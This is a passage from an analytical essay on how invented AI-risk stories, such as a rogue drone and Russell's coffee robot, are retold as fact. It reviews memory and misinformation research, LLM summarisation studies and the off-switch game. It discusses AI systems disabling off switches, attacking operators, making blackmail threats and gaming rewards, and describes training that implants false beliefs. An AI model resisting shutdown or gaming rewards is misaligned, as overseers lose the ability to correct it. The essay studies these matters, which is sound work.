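> Imagine a hospital that lets an AI system run its emergency department and rewards it for short waits. In the first week, the average wait falls from four hours to one. Then a nurse notices that the system is sending patients home before a doctor has seen them. The hospital starts deducting points for this, so the system locks the front door at noon.

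Anyone who starts quoting at the second sentence leaves out the only word that marks the case as invented. That excerpt is still fairly harmless, since a reader would want to know which hospital it means. An excerpt that starts at the third sentence is more convincing because it has a witness and a discovery, like a news report. The fourth sentence doesn't make sense alone, so anyone using it has to reword it, perhaps as "A hospital deducted points from its AI for sending patients home too early, so the AI locked the front door." That version spells out what "this" refers to and puts the verbs in the past tense, but adds no events.

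English speakers use the present tense for imagined cases, but also for film plots, headlines and lively accounts of real events. A listener who mistakes a thought experiment for one of these lively accounts will naturally retell it in the past tense.

The paperclip machine and the cleaning robot can lose their labels as thought experiments in the same way. The published texts show how little wording has to be left out for either one to read as a real event, but not how many readers are misled.

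Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, a paper on how AI systems compress their notes, points out that many languages have obligatory grammatical markers for the source of a statement. Speakers of those languages must indicate whether they saw what they are asserting, inferred it or heard it from someone. In English such words are optional, and Kwon argues that this makes them easy to delete. Speakers of the other languages don't necessarily make fewer mistakes about invented stories, because a marker for "someone told me" is correct for both a true report and a thought experiment.

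### Keeping the story and forgetting the source

Readers who saw the label may still forget it. Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from *source monitoring*. In an influential 1993 paper, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people usually judge a memory's source when they recall it, rather than retrieving a stored tag that names it. They rely on clues such as how much they can picture, whether they remember the occasion, and how plausible the content is. The judgement is often quick and usually right.

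Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and places than memories of imagined ones. A vivid story supplies those details too, so on this account it is harder for listeners to remember that the story was hypothetical. For example, a drone that attacks a communication tower is easier to picture than an agent that maximizes a badly specified reward.

*Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes two safeguards besides source monitoring. A memory can be linked to the idea of fiction, and people can reason about the content. According to the paper, these mechanisms mostly keep fact and fiction apart but let some information through. Reasoning about the content helps with the paperclip story, but not much with the coffee robot.

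The best-known experiments on this leakage used short stories that contained true and false statements about the real world. In Marsh, Meade and Roediger's *Learning Facts From Fiction* (2003), people read the stories and, after a short delay, took a general-knowledge test. They used information from the stories to answer the questions, whether it was right or wrong, and reading a story more than once strengthened the effect. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but they also partly lost track of the source. Reading the stories made them more likely to believe they had known the answers before the experiment, even false answers that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

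Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, warned students that the stories contained errors, but the students relied on those errors just as much. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left readers more attention for spotting mistakes, didn't help either. Readers relied on the errors less only when they were asked to look for errors after every sentence. Even then, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013), they later repeated 5 percent of the errors they had noticed.

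These results apply most directly to the background claims in an AI story. Someone who hears about the coffee robot could come to believe that today's robots resist being switched off, and later think they had always known this. Believing that the plot itself had happened would be a bigger mistake. Source monitoring gives reasons to expect it sometimes, but Marsh and her colleagues didn't test for it.

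A label may also have little effect on how people read. *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017) reports an online experiment in which 1,742 people each read a short story that the researchers had introduced as based on either true or fictional events. The introduction made no difference to their reading behaviour. Earlier studies had found differences, but most had compared newspaper articles with literature, which gives readers more cues than a single word does.

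### What a correction leaves behind

If a label gets lost, someone can restore it, as the Air Force and the Royal Aeronautical Society did with the drone. People who never see the correction will go on believing the story, and even people who remember the correction may go on using the false information, which psychologists call the *continued-influence effect*.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the classic experiment in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message indicated that somebody had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one retracted this. The researchers then asked questions that the messages hadn't answered, such as what could have caused the explosions. Many people still mentioned the materials in the closet. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions*, which reviews this research, notes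 that the effect appears even in people who demonstrably remember the correction. Studies of this kind usually include a group that never receives the false information. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically reduces people's reliance on the false information, but often not to the level of that group.

Corrections do not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, but the remaining effect is small on average. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found a remaining correlation of about 0.05, where 0 would mean that the correction had worked completely. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and worse after a delay or when people had seen the false claim several times. The drone correction came from the source, since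 Hamilton himself withdrew the story, but by then many people had seen it repeatedly.

In the fire experiments, withdrawing the cause left the warehouse fire unexplained, and Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the withdrawn cause when they received another one to replace it. Withdrawing the drone story leaves nothing to explain, because the events in it never happened, so people may find it easier to give up. But the story is also frightening, which may make it harder to give up. In the first study in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, negative misinformation still influenced people after a correction, while positive misinformation did not. The corrections reduced both effects by about the same amount, but the negative claims had changed people's attitudes more to begin with. Nobody has tested which of these factors matters more for stories about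 AI.

People forget corrections over time, but they seldom end up believing a claim more than if nobody had corrected it. In 2005, however, Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported that repeatedly telling older adults that a health claim was false made them more likely, three days later, to remember it as true. Other researchers extended this into a general "familiarity backfire effect", in which repeating a myth to correct it strengthens people's belief in it. Later experiments mostly failed to find this effect, so the research gives fact-checkers no good reason to avoid repeating the drone story when they debunk it.

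The style of a correction doesn't seem to matter much either. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) reported this in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. Even a vivid story doesn't seem to need an equally vivid correction. *You don't have to tell a story!* compared corrections in story form with plain factual ones in three experiments and found that the story form wasn't necessary.

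### From the paper to the press release to the news

Some labels disappear before a story reaches the public. Health research has the best measurements of this. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories. They looked for three changes in wording between stages: stronger advice to readers, correlations turned into causes, and results in animals turned into results in people.

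| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News that had it when the press release did | News that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation told as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result told as human | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the hype that people often blame on journalists was already in the text that universities sent them. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but copying is still the obvious explanation, given how far apart the last two columns are. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison with research from 2014 and 2015 and found the association again. The earlier work had also found no sign that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage, so universities apparently gained little by exaggerating. The same team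 reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) that press releases overstated causes less often after the original study.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* notes that press releases rarely include caveats to their strong claims, and that journalists, who have to write more in less time, often use the text without checking it enough.

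None of these studies counted invented cases that were later retold as real. The closest comparison is the last row of the table, on mouse results retold as results about people. That retelling drops the words that tied the result to its setting, as happens when someone retells a staged test as an incident. The drone story also fits the pattern, since the society's summary served the same role as a press release and already contained the main error.

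Academic writers make mistakes about their sources even though they have more time than journalists and their readers can look up the references. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies in which researchers had checked whether cited works supported the statements that cited them. About 25 percent of the citations had some error, and about 12 percent had a major one. The estimates varied widely, but even the lowest was 6.7 percent. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and 32,000 citations, and the estimate fell to about 17 percent.

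In the 2015 review, less than a sixth of the problems came from writers citing each other instead of the original, as generations of writers did with the tank detector. Citing the original is therefore only a partial safeguard, because authors also misreport works that they cite directly. Nobody has calculated a similar error rate for writing about AI risk. One footnote credits Bostrom's 2003 paper with words from a 2014 interview, but one example isn't enough to show whether AI writers make such errors more or less often than doctors.

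### Language models as retellers

More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them ask a language model to summarise a text instead of reading it. If the model drops a label, they may never know there was one. Experiments on this have used medical notes, rumours and false facts, not stories about AI, but some measure the loss of a label more directly than the research on people does.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three language models 1,200 medical documents and asked for either a summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. The documents contained 9,184 statements that the researchers had sorted by certainty, from firm denials to phrases such as "possible pneumonia" and conditions that a doctor only wanted to check. The models often left a condition out. When they did mention it, they kept the original level of certainty less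 than half the time, rewrote 38 to 45 percent of the statements as definite, and made only about 1 to 2 percent less certain.

Explicit instructions to preserve uncertainty helped, but even the best result was only about 63 percent. The problem doesn't seem to be that models can't recognise a hedge. When the researchers showed one of the models a single statement and asked how certain it was, the model chose the right level 78 percent of the time. (The researchers found the statements with an automatic method that was right in 82 percent of the cases they checked, so the exact figures are somewhat rough.)

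Kwon tested whether the position of a label matters, using 60 claims that each had a status, such as rumour or unconfirmed report. Kwon wrote the status either in brackets within the sentence or as a separate labelled field, mixed the claim with other notes, and had a model condense all eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the status 14 percent of the time when it was in brackets and 30 percent of the time when it was in a labelled field. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 41 and 56 percent.

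In many of the losses, the model dropped the claim entirely, which misleads nobody. The harm comes when the model keeps the claim but drops its status. At the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28 percent of the bracketed claims as plain facts, but only 11 percent of those with a labelled field. Making the brackets longer didn't help. Both models date from 2025 and worked within extremely tight limits, so an ordinary summary by a current model should lose less.

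*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that model-written summaries of scientific papers were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to state a finding more broadly than the evidence allowed. A summary of a blackmail test would make this kind of error if it left out that the company was invented.

Such losses can build up when one model's output becomes another's input. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated a text back and forth between languages, and longer chains generally distorted it more. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems passed on texts 100 times, and people then read either the original or the final version. Readers found the final versions more polished and credible, although they contained less accurate information. So readers can't rely on clumsy writing to warn them that a story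 has been retold many times.

#### Labels in training data

A model can also lose a label while learning from a text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. In one variation, they began every document with a warning that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. They also used a longer warning that identified the untrue parts.

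The model treated plausible claims as true about as often after training with the warnings as after training without them. The warnings reduced this tendency only for absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity. Yet when shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and identified the documents as false.

One kind of label did work. The researchers turned the material into conversations that included an instruction to *pretend* that the false claims were true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. This suggests that a label that changes how the model responds during training may protect it better than a note that the content is false. But 40,000 documents about a single claim is far more than a model would see about a rogue drone, and Slocum and colleagues were trying to implant the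 claims.

Chatbots and some scientists have also missed a plain label outside a controlled training experiment. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two papers about it online. The papers thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated, "This entire paper is made up." Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that several chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition by that April. Some scientists also cited the papers, apparently without reading them. The papers were a hoax with clues in it rather than an open thought experiment, because the team wanted to see whether the condition would spread.

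Models can miss corrections as well. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model, to assess 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. It assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem. When the researchers asked it about 61 claims from retracted papers, about two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model is now old, and some of the retractions may have come too late for its training data, but the answers are equally wrong for users whatever the reason.

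More recent tests of chatbots give mixed results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models repeated false claims to its staff before and after it published its fact-checks.

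Models can also reject false claims about familiar subjects. The tests in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) included false claims that the model Qwen3-8B had rejected, mostly implausible ones about well-known people and things, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. Extra training made models believe at least 74 percent of these claims, but without that training, a model's existing knowledge gives some protection. It probably helps with the paperclip machine too, because so many texts that mention the machine also call it a thought experiment. An invented case from a single lecture, which a few people have retold without its first sentence, has no such protection.

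## What an invented case can and cannot show

Some people who tell these stories don't much mind if the label gets lost. After withdrawing the drone story, Colonel Hamilton still called its outcome plausible, and Neil Fraser thought it didn't really matter whether the tank detector was apocryphal. Neither of them spelled out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. The story illustrates a mechanism that really exists.
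2. The mechanism doesn't depend on this one instance.
3. So it doesn't matter whether the instance happened.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a story really happened. A driving instructor can make up a crash to explain stopping distances, and what the pupil learns about them is still true even if the pupil later finds out that nobody crashed.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for the tank detector, since networks do learn accidental features of their training pictures, such as the bubbles around Dietterich's insects. The drone story is harder to defend, because its badly chosen reward is based on observation but its attack on the supervisor is not. Someone who defends the story by saying the mechanism is real usually has evidence about rewards, not about the attack that worries the audience.

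The evidence for the mechanism also has to come from outside the story. Dietterich could safely mention the tanks because he had a real case, the bubbles. But a listener who has never heard of a network learning the wrong thing will take the tanks as the reason to believe that networks do this. For that listener, it is circular to defend the story as harmless because the mechanism is real, since the story is their only reason to believe in the mechanism.

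The second premise is true of almost any mechanism. Ice would make roads slippery even if one particular car had never skidded. But people know that ice makes roads slippery because cars have skidded, and each instance matters more when there are few others. If one skid out of thousands turns out to be made up, nobody has to change their mind about ice. When Hamilton withdrew his story, there was no other drone incident to use as evidence.

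The conclusion therefore follows only when the speaker is using the story purely to explain something. One way to check is to put the word "imagine" back at the front of the story. If the speaker's point is just as strong, the story's truth didn't matter, and the speaker could have said "imagine" in the first place. If the point gets weaker, the audience was treating the story as evidence. The defence gives no good reason to leave the word out in either case.

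### Galileo's tied stones

Physicists have long drawn conclusions from imagined cases, and the standard example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. According to Galileo, Aristotle held that a body ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Fowler's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration* reprints the passage from *Two New Sciences* (1638) in which Galileo's spokesman, Salviati, offers to refute this claim "even without further experiment".

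Galileo's character Salviati imagines tying a large stone that falls with a speed of eight to a small one that falls with a speed of four. The slow stone should hold the fast one back, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule that heavier stones fall faster, it should fall at more than eight. Both can't be right, so Salviati concludes that the rule is false and that stones of the same material all fall at the same speed.

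This argument works without anyone dropping anything, yet the best-known story about Galileo has him dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. It comes from his pupil and biographer Vincenzo Viviani, who wrote in 1654, some sixty years after the supposed event, that Galileo did this repeatedly in front of the other professors and all the students. Galileo left no account of it. Most historians think it was only a thought experiment, although Stillman Drake, a modern biographer, believed Viviani.

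Most historians think Galileo never dropped balls from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. If they are right, the story is a much older example of an imagined case retold as an event, and it seems to have done physics no harm. Galileo's argument about the falling stones doesn't depend on the tower. There was also a real test, described in a 1586 book by the Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin. He and Jan Cornets de Groot dropped two lead balls 30 feet, one ten times as heavy as the other, and found that they landed together.

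The speakers in Galileo's dialogue argue about whether Aristotle ran an experiment. Simplicio, who takes Aristotle's side, thinks he did, because Aristotle used the word "see" when he wrote "We see the heavier". Salviati doubts it, and later complains that the word gives the impression that Aristotle had run one.

Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, finds the tied-stones argument suggestive but not decisive. A follower of Aristotle could answer that properly joined stones are a single body with its own natural speed, so there is no slow part to hold anything back. If the stones aren't properly joined, they are still two bodies, so there is no heavier body that should fall faster. This defence needs a rule for when two stones count as one, such as requiring them to be at rest when they are joined. The rule sounds contrived, but it takes an experiment to refute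 it.

Schrenk also offers a parody. A large and a small portion of ice cream in one bowl must be better than the large portion alone, because there is more ice cream, and also worse, because the small portion lowers the average quality. So all portions must be equally good.

Aristotle could be wrong that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones without all bodies falling at the same speed, since light bodies might fall faster. To reach his law, Galileo would have to repeat the argument against that possibility and also assume that a single rule covers all bodies.

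### Arguments with pictures

Schrenk tests the tied stones by writing the case out as numbered premises and asking which ones an opponent could refuse. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton argues that this should always be possible, because thought experiments are arguments told as vivid stories. In his view, thinking alone can only transform what people already know, so anything they learn about the world from a thought experiment has to come from its premises. A thought experiment can go wrong in the same ways as any other argument, through a false premise or a bad step.

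Norton points out that thought experiments sometimes come in pairs that contradict each other. In one example, an engineer doubles the radius of a helicopter's rotor and halves the speed at which it turns. By Norton's reckoning, the rotor now moves twice as much air per second at half the speed, so the lift stays the same. If the engineer repeats this forever, the result is an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still holds up the helicopter. The opposing thought experiment starts with a rotor that isn't turning. It produces no lift, and doubling its size doesn't help, so an infinitely large rotor at rest produces none either. Both thought experiments are easy to follow, but at least one must be wrong, and the only way to find out which is to look for the bad premise or step.

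Norton also warns on his website that storytelling conventions give authors great freedom to decide which parts of a case are typical and which they can ignore. He blames the misuse of that freedom in one thought experiment for decades of confused science. The drone story depends on such choices, for example giving the drone a tower it could blow up.

James Robert Brown defends the best-known rival view in *Do Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism?*, arguing that at least some thought experiments give us knowledge of nature that doesn't rest, even implicitly, on observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards Galileo's argument as one of a few special cases in which people grasp a law of nature much as they grasp a truth of mathematics, although they can still be mistaken. Critics object that he gives no criteria for telling good thought experiments from bad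 ones.

The dispute matters less for stories about AI than for physics. Even if Brown is right about Galileo, whether a particular company's software will resist being switched off is not a law of nature, and people probably can't find out by thought alone.

### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. It is also easy to imagine a robot that leaves the switch alone because the person reaching for it may know something about the coffee that the robot doesn't. Choosing between the two stories therefore takes an argument, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides one. Russell co-wrote the paper, which credits the coffee line to a 2016 article of his, so the line is a little older than the Vanity Fair quotation.

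The paper turns the problem into a game with two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action, such as fetching the coffee, that would be worth some amount U to the human. It is trying to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
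- It can tell her its plan and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Assume first that the human never makes a mistake. She lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. If E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

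The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. The robot therefore does at least as well, on average, by leaving the switch alone.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the coffee is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20, because her doctor may have told her to avoid it. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the robot in the bad case. So by its own estimate, the robot does best by keeping the switch working.

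Waiting can be better than both acting and switching off only if what happens to the switch is linked to what is good for the human. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whether acting was good or bad for the human, waiting would amount to choosing at random between acting and switching off, and on average it could never beat the better of the two.

The result changes if the robot is certain of U. If it is sure that U is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing from the switch. If there is any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, waiting is worth less than 10, and the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot certain of U, deferring is the best choice only if the human is perfectly rational.

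The table compares a human who never errs with one who makes the wrong choice one time in five. (The paper uses a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

| What the robot believes about U | Human errs | Act | Switch off | Wait | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% +10, 40% −20 | Never | −2 | 0 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% +10, 40% −20 | 1 in 5 | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | Wait |
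| 90% +10, 10% −20 | Never | 7 | 0 | 9 | Wait |
| 90% +10, 10% −20 | 1 in 5 | 7 | 0 | 6.8 | Act |
| Certain of +10 | Never | 10 | 0 | 10 | Act or wait |
| Certain of +10 | 1 in 5 | 10 | 0 | 8 | Act |

Some uncertainty is not always enough to make a robot defer, since one that is 90 percent sure it is right overrides a human who errs one time in five. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the robot estimates what the human wants from her signals, and proves that if her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

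A machine should sometimes override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Designers also can't make a robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be useless. The model covers only a single decision, and the human's choice about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about the coffee from that source, and then decide what to do.

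In the calculation, the robot has a motive to protect itself because it is certain about its errand and the human might make a mistake, whereas Russell's slogan makes it sound as if any robot with an errand would protect itself. This suggests making the robot less certain as a remedy. None of this requires a real robot to have fetched coffee. The invented robot is also enough to answer people who think a machine will resist being switched off only if someone programs it to preserve itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a type of thought experiment that refutes a claim by showing that something the claim rules out is possible, and the coffee robot can work this way.

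The argument assumes a machine that has beliefs about U and picks the option with the highest expected value. A mathematical proof can't show whether any real system is similar enough to this machine for the conclusion to apply. Researchers have since tested shutdown behaviour in real models.

### How far a story should move a belief

An invented case can't show that real systems behave in a certain way, or how often they do. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that drones sometimes turn on their operators in simulations. She then hears a report of such a case, and judges that she would be five times as likely to hear it if the claim were true as if it were false. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, she multiplies the odds by five. This gives odds of 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about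 36 percent.

Now suppose somebody made the story up. A speaker can invent a rogue drone whether or not real drones ever behave like this, so the listener is equally likely to hear the story in either case. Her odds are multiplied by one, and her probability stays at 10 percent. If she first took the story for a report and later learns that it was invented, she should return from 36 percent to 10. The experiments on corrections suggest that people don't always fully return to their earlier estimate.

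Several invented cases can mislead a reader much more than one. Shah's editorial presents a room-cleaning AI and the Air Force drone as two simulations with the same lesson. If a reader took them for independent reports, each five times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, her odds would rise from 1 to 9 (10 percent) to 25 to 9 (about 74 percent). If both cases were invented, her estimate should stay at 10 percent.

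An invented case may provide a little evidence when an expert vouches for it. Hamilton's job gives some weight to his opinion that the drone story was plausible, but it is still an opinion, and Shanahan disagreed with him. An argument can also rightly change a listener's mind, as the off-switch calculation might, but the calculation should convince her just as much without the coffee story.

Frequency is harder still to establish. Even a true report of a single event doesn't give a rate, because it leaves out all the times when nothing happened. Anthropic ran its blackmail test 100 times for each model, so readers can see how often the models made threats in that artificial situation. The drone story has no runs to count, so nobody can work out a rate from it.

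### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to a similar use of films in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people often asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and some defended the films as useful examples. He answered that *The Matrix* is "not an example" because it never happened.

Yudkowsky argues that people reason as if the events in the films had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet, and could serve as a precedent. He doesn't accuse audiences of believing the films, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator story. He once made the same mistake himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who didn't seem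 very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending somebody who didn't exist.

People can remember that the paperclip machine is a thought experiment and still count it among the things AI has been known to do. This mistake is milder than believing the drone story happened, but it is probably more common, because labeling the case as a thought experiment doesn't prevent it.

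Yudkowsky also objects that a storyteller has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. In his parody of a story told with probabilities, the hero's weapon is a titanium sword (30 percent), a crowbar (20 percent) or a black discus (45 percent). Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If the drone story had five steps, and each had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3 percent.

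He warns separately against "arguing from imaginary evidence", such as claiming that you would find a pot of gold if you went to the end of the rainbow, and that this proves the point. Hamilton came close to this when he said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment. A prediction of how a test would turn out can't count as its result.

People usually defend such stories by saying they help readers notice possibilities. Some of Yudkowsky's readers have argued that fiction provides little evidence but can offer insight, by suggesting a hypothesis the reader had never considered and that deserves some probability. This is a good point, because researchers can't test for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

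Yudkowsky thinks that finding the right hypothesis is most of the work, which is why films annoy him. A scriptwriter picks one future out of an enormous number because it is exciting, and audiences then debate whether it will happen. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct, which might be much more probable than a heroic victory over robots but wouldn't be much fun to watch.

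A story is a better guide to what is worth testing when its author arrived at it through an argument. The coffee robot is a good guide because the argument behind it, about goals and off switches, gives a reason to test shutdown. The drone story rests on the same argument, but the exploding tower is there mostly for the plot.

### The costs of each mistake

Presenting an invented case as fact can do damage even when the speaker's general point is correct, because listeners who find out may stop believing that speaker's true reports as well. Suppose a careful speaker would report a rogue drone half the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false. Hearing the report should then multiply a listener's odds that the claim is true by five. If she learns that an earlier story was invented, she may decide there is a 30 percent chance that this speaker would report a rogue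 drone whether or not the claim is true. The two chances rise to 65 and 37 percent, and the factor falls to about 1.8. A true report that would have raised her confidence in the claim from 10 percent to 36 percent now raises it only to 16 percent.

Other people may lose listeners' trust too. A listener who doesn't distinguish one AI expert from another may also discount OpenAI's account of the boat, which really did go round in circles. It isn't clear how much the drone story reduced trust in anyone.

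Treating every invented case as worthless also has a downside, because people who listened only to reports of real incidents would have to ignore each new danger until it had hurt somebody. They would have dismissed the off-switch argument in 2016, when it was already a reason for designers to worry about machines that are too sure of their goals.

Readers can also dismiss real findings that resemble a film. The editors who wrote up Hamilton's talk put it under a heading about Skynet. A reader who has learned to ignore Skynet stories could easily ignore a real test result with a similar plot.

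A speaker can largely avoid both problems by saying that the case is invented and then giving the argument. The audience loses only the extra conviction that comes from thinking the story happened, which it shouldn't have had anyway. Labeling the story as invented may not even reduce attention much, since the label made no difference to readers in the experiment by Hartung and colleagues. A speaker who wants the extra conviction needs a real case, and there are dozens of real cases of machines exploiting a badly chosen reward.

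## Ways of labelling cases in papers, databases and talks

Speakers who want a real case can find one in the collections researchers have been building for years. Victoria Krakovna, first author of the DeepMind post on specification gaming, put a public list online in April 2018, starting with 30 examples from other people's lists. Anyone can suggest another through a form, and she checks whether it fits the definition, which excludes results that are only surprising or only poor. Many of the examples came from Gwern Branwen, whose page on the tank detector also lists documented cases that people could use instead of the tank story.

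The number of cases was itself useful. Krakovna found that people who hear one example tend to reply that the designers could just close that loophole, and that this reply is much harder to maintain after hearing fifty examples.

She selects entries by type of failure, regardless of setting, so a program in a video game and a machine in a workshop could both qualify. Readers may have to open the original source to learn whether a case involved any hardware.

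*AI Finds A Way* gives each case much more space. Dharna and colleagues present it as a sequel to a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and others, which gathered odd results from artificial evolution. Those results had mostly circulated by word of mouth. Dharna and colleagues print the researchers' own words as block quotes, list the source of every anecdote in a supplement, and sometimes contacted the people involved to clear up details. They say in the introduction that they included one staged demonstration.

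Block quotes can preserve doubts that a paraphrase would lose. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy, helped to develop Cicero, Meta's program for playing it. He recalls that Cicero sometimes stopped answering an ally when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage, then opened the next round by apologising for not having seen the message in time. He says it did this "presumably because in training data" people often say so after a silence. A paraphrase that dropped "presumably" would present Zijlstra's guess about the cause as a finding.

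Readers of a first-hand account know whose memory they are relying on, even though that memory may be wrong. Fredkin, for example, may have misremembered the tank meeting after fifty years.

### Incident databases

From early on, the AI Incident Database has tried to exclude invented cases. According to its own history, the people who searched for its early entries left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm. That left many submissions that didn't qualify but still seemed worth keeping. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a separate class for these, called "issues", in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*.

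The current rules are in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". Editors have to answer five questions before they create an incident:

1. Was there a specific event?
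2. Can they identify an AI system?
3. Did the AI help to cause what happened?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Atherton and McGregor's list of exclusions begins with thought experiments, forecasts and speculative scenarios, and later includes model errors confined to testing.

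These rules would have excluded the drone story even before Colonel Hamilton withdrew it, because a death inside a simulation harms nobody. The AI Incident Database seems to have left it out. In June 2026, its *US Air Force* page listed only one case, a Patriot missile that shot down a British jet in 2003 and killed two people. Its *United States military* page didn't have the drone story in November either. An entry could be filed under another name, but these are the obvious places to look.

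The fourth question protects the database better than its rules about sources do. When two reports are equally good, Atherton and McGregor prefer the earliest one that is free to read. In the drone case, that would have been the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary, which already contained the main error.

The CoastRunners boat, listed in the database as Incident 65, is harder to explain. Under the current guide, an editor would probably reject it because the boat existed only in a video game. But Atherton and McGregor describe their exclusions as presumptions and want any clean-up of old records to be a planned project, so the entry may stay in the database for some time.

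The database's titles often include hedging words, placed next to the claim in doubt. One title from 2026 begins "Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System Was Reportedly Implicated" and goes on to mention the American strike on a primary school in Iran. "Purportedly" applies to whether AI ran the targeting and "reportedly" to whether the system was involved, but neither word applies to whether the strike happened.

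Adding "reportedly" to a title is good practice for disputed events, but it wouldn't have helped much with the drone story. "Drone Reportedly Killed Operator in Simulated Test" would have been an accurate title on 1 June 2023. Readers would have understood that the evidence might be weak, but not that somebody might have made the whole thing up.

#### The OECD's monitor

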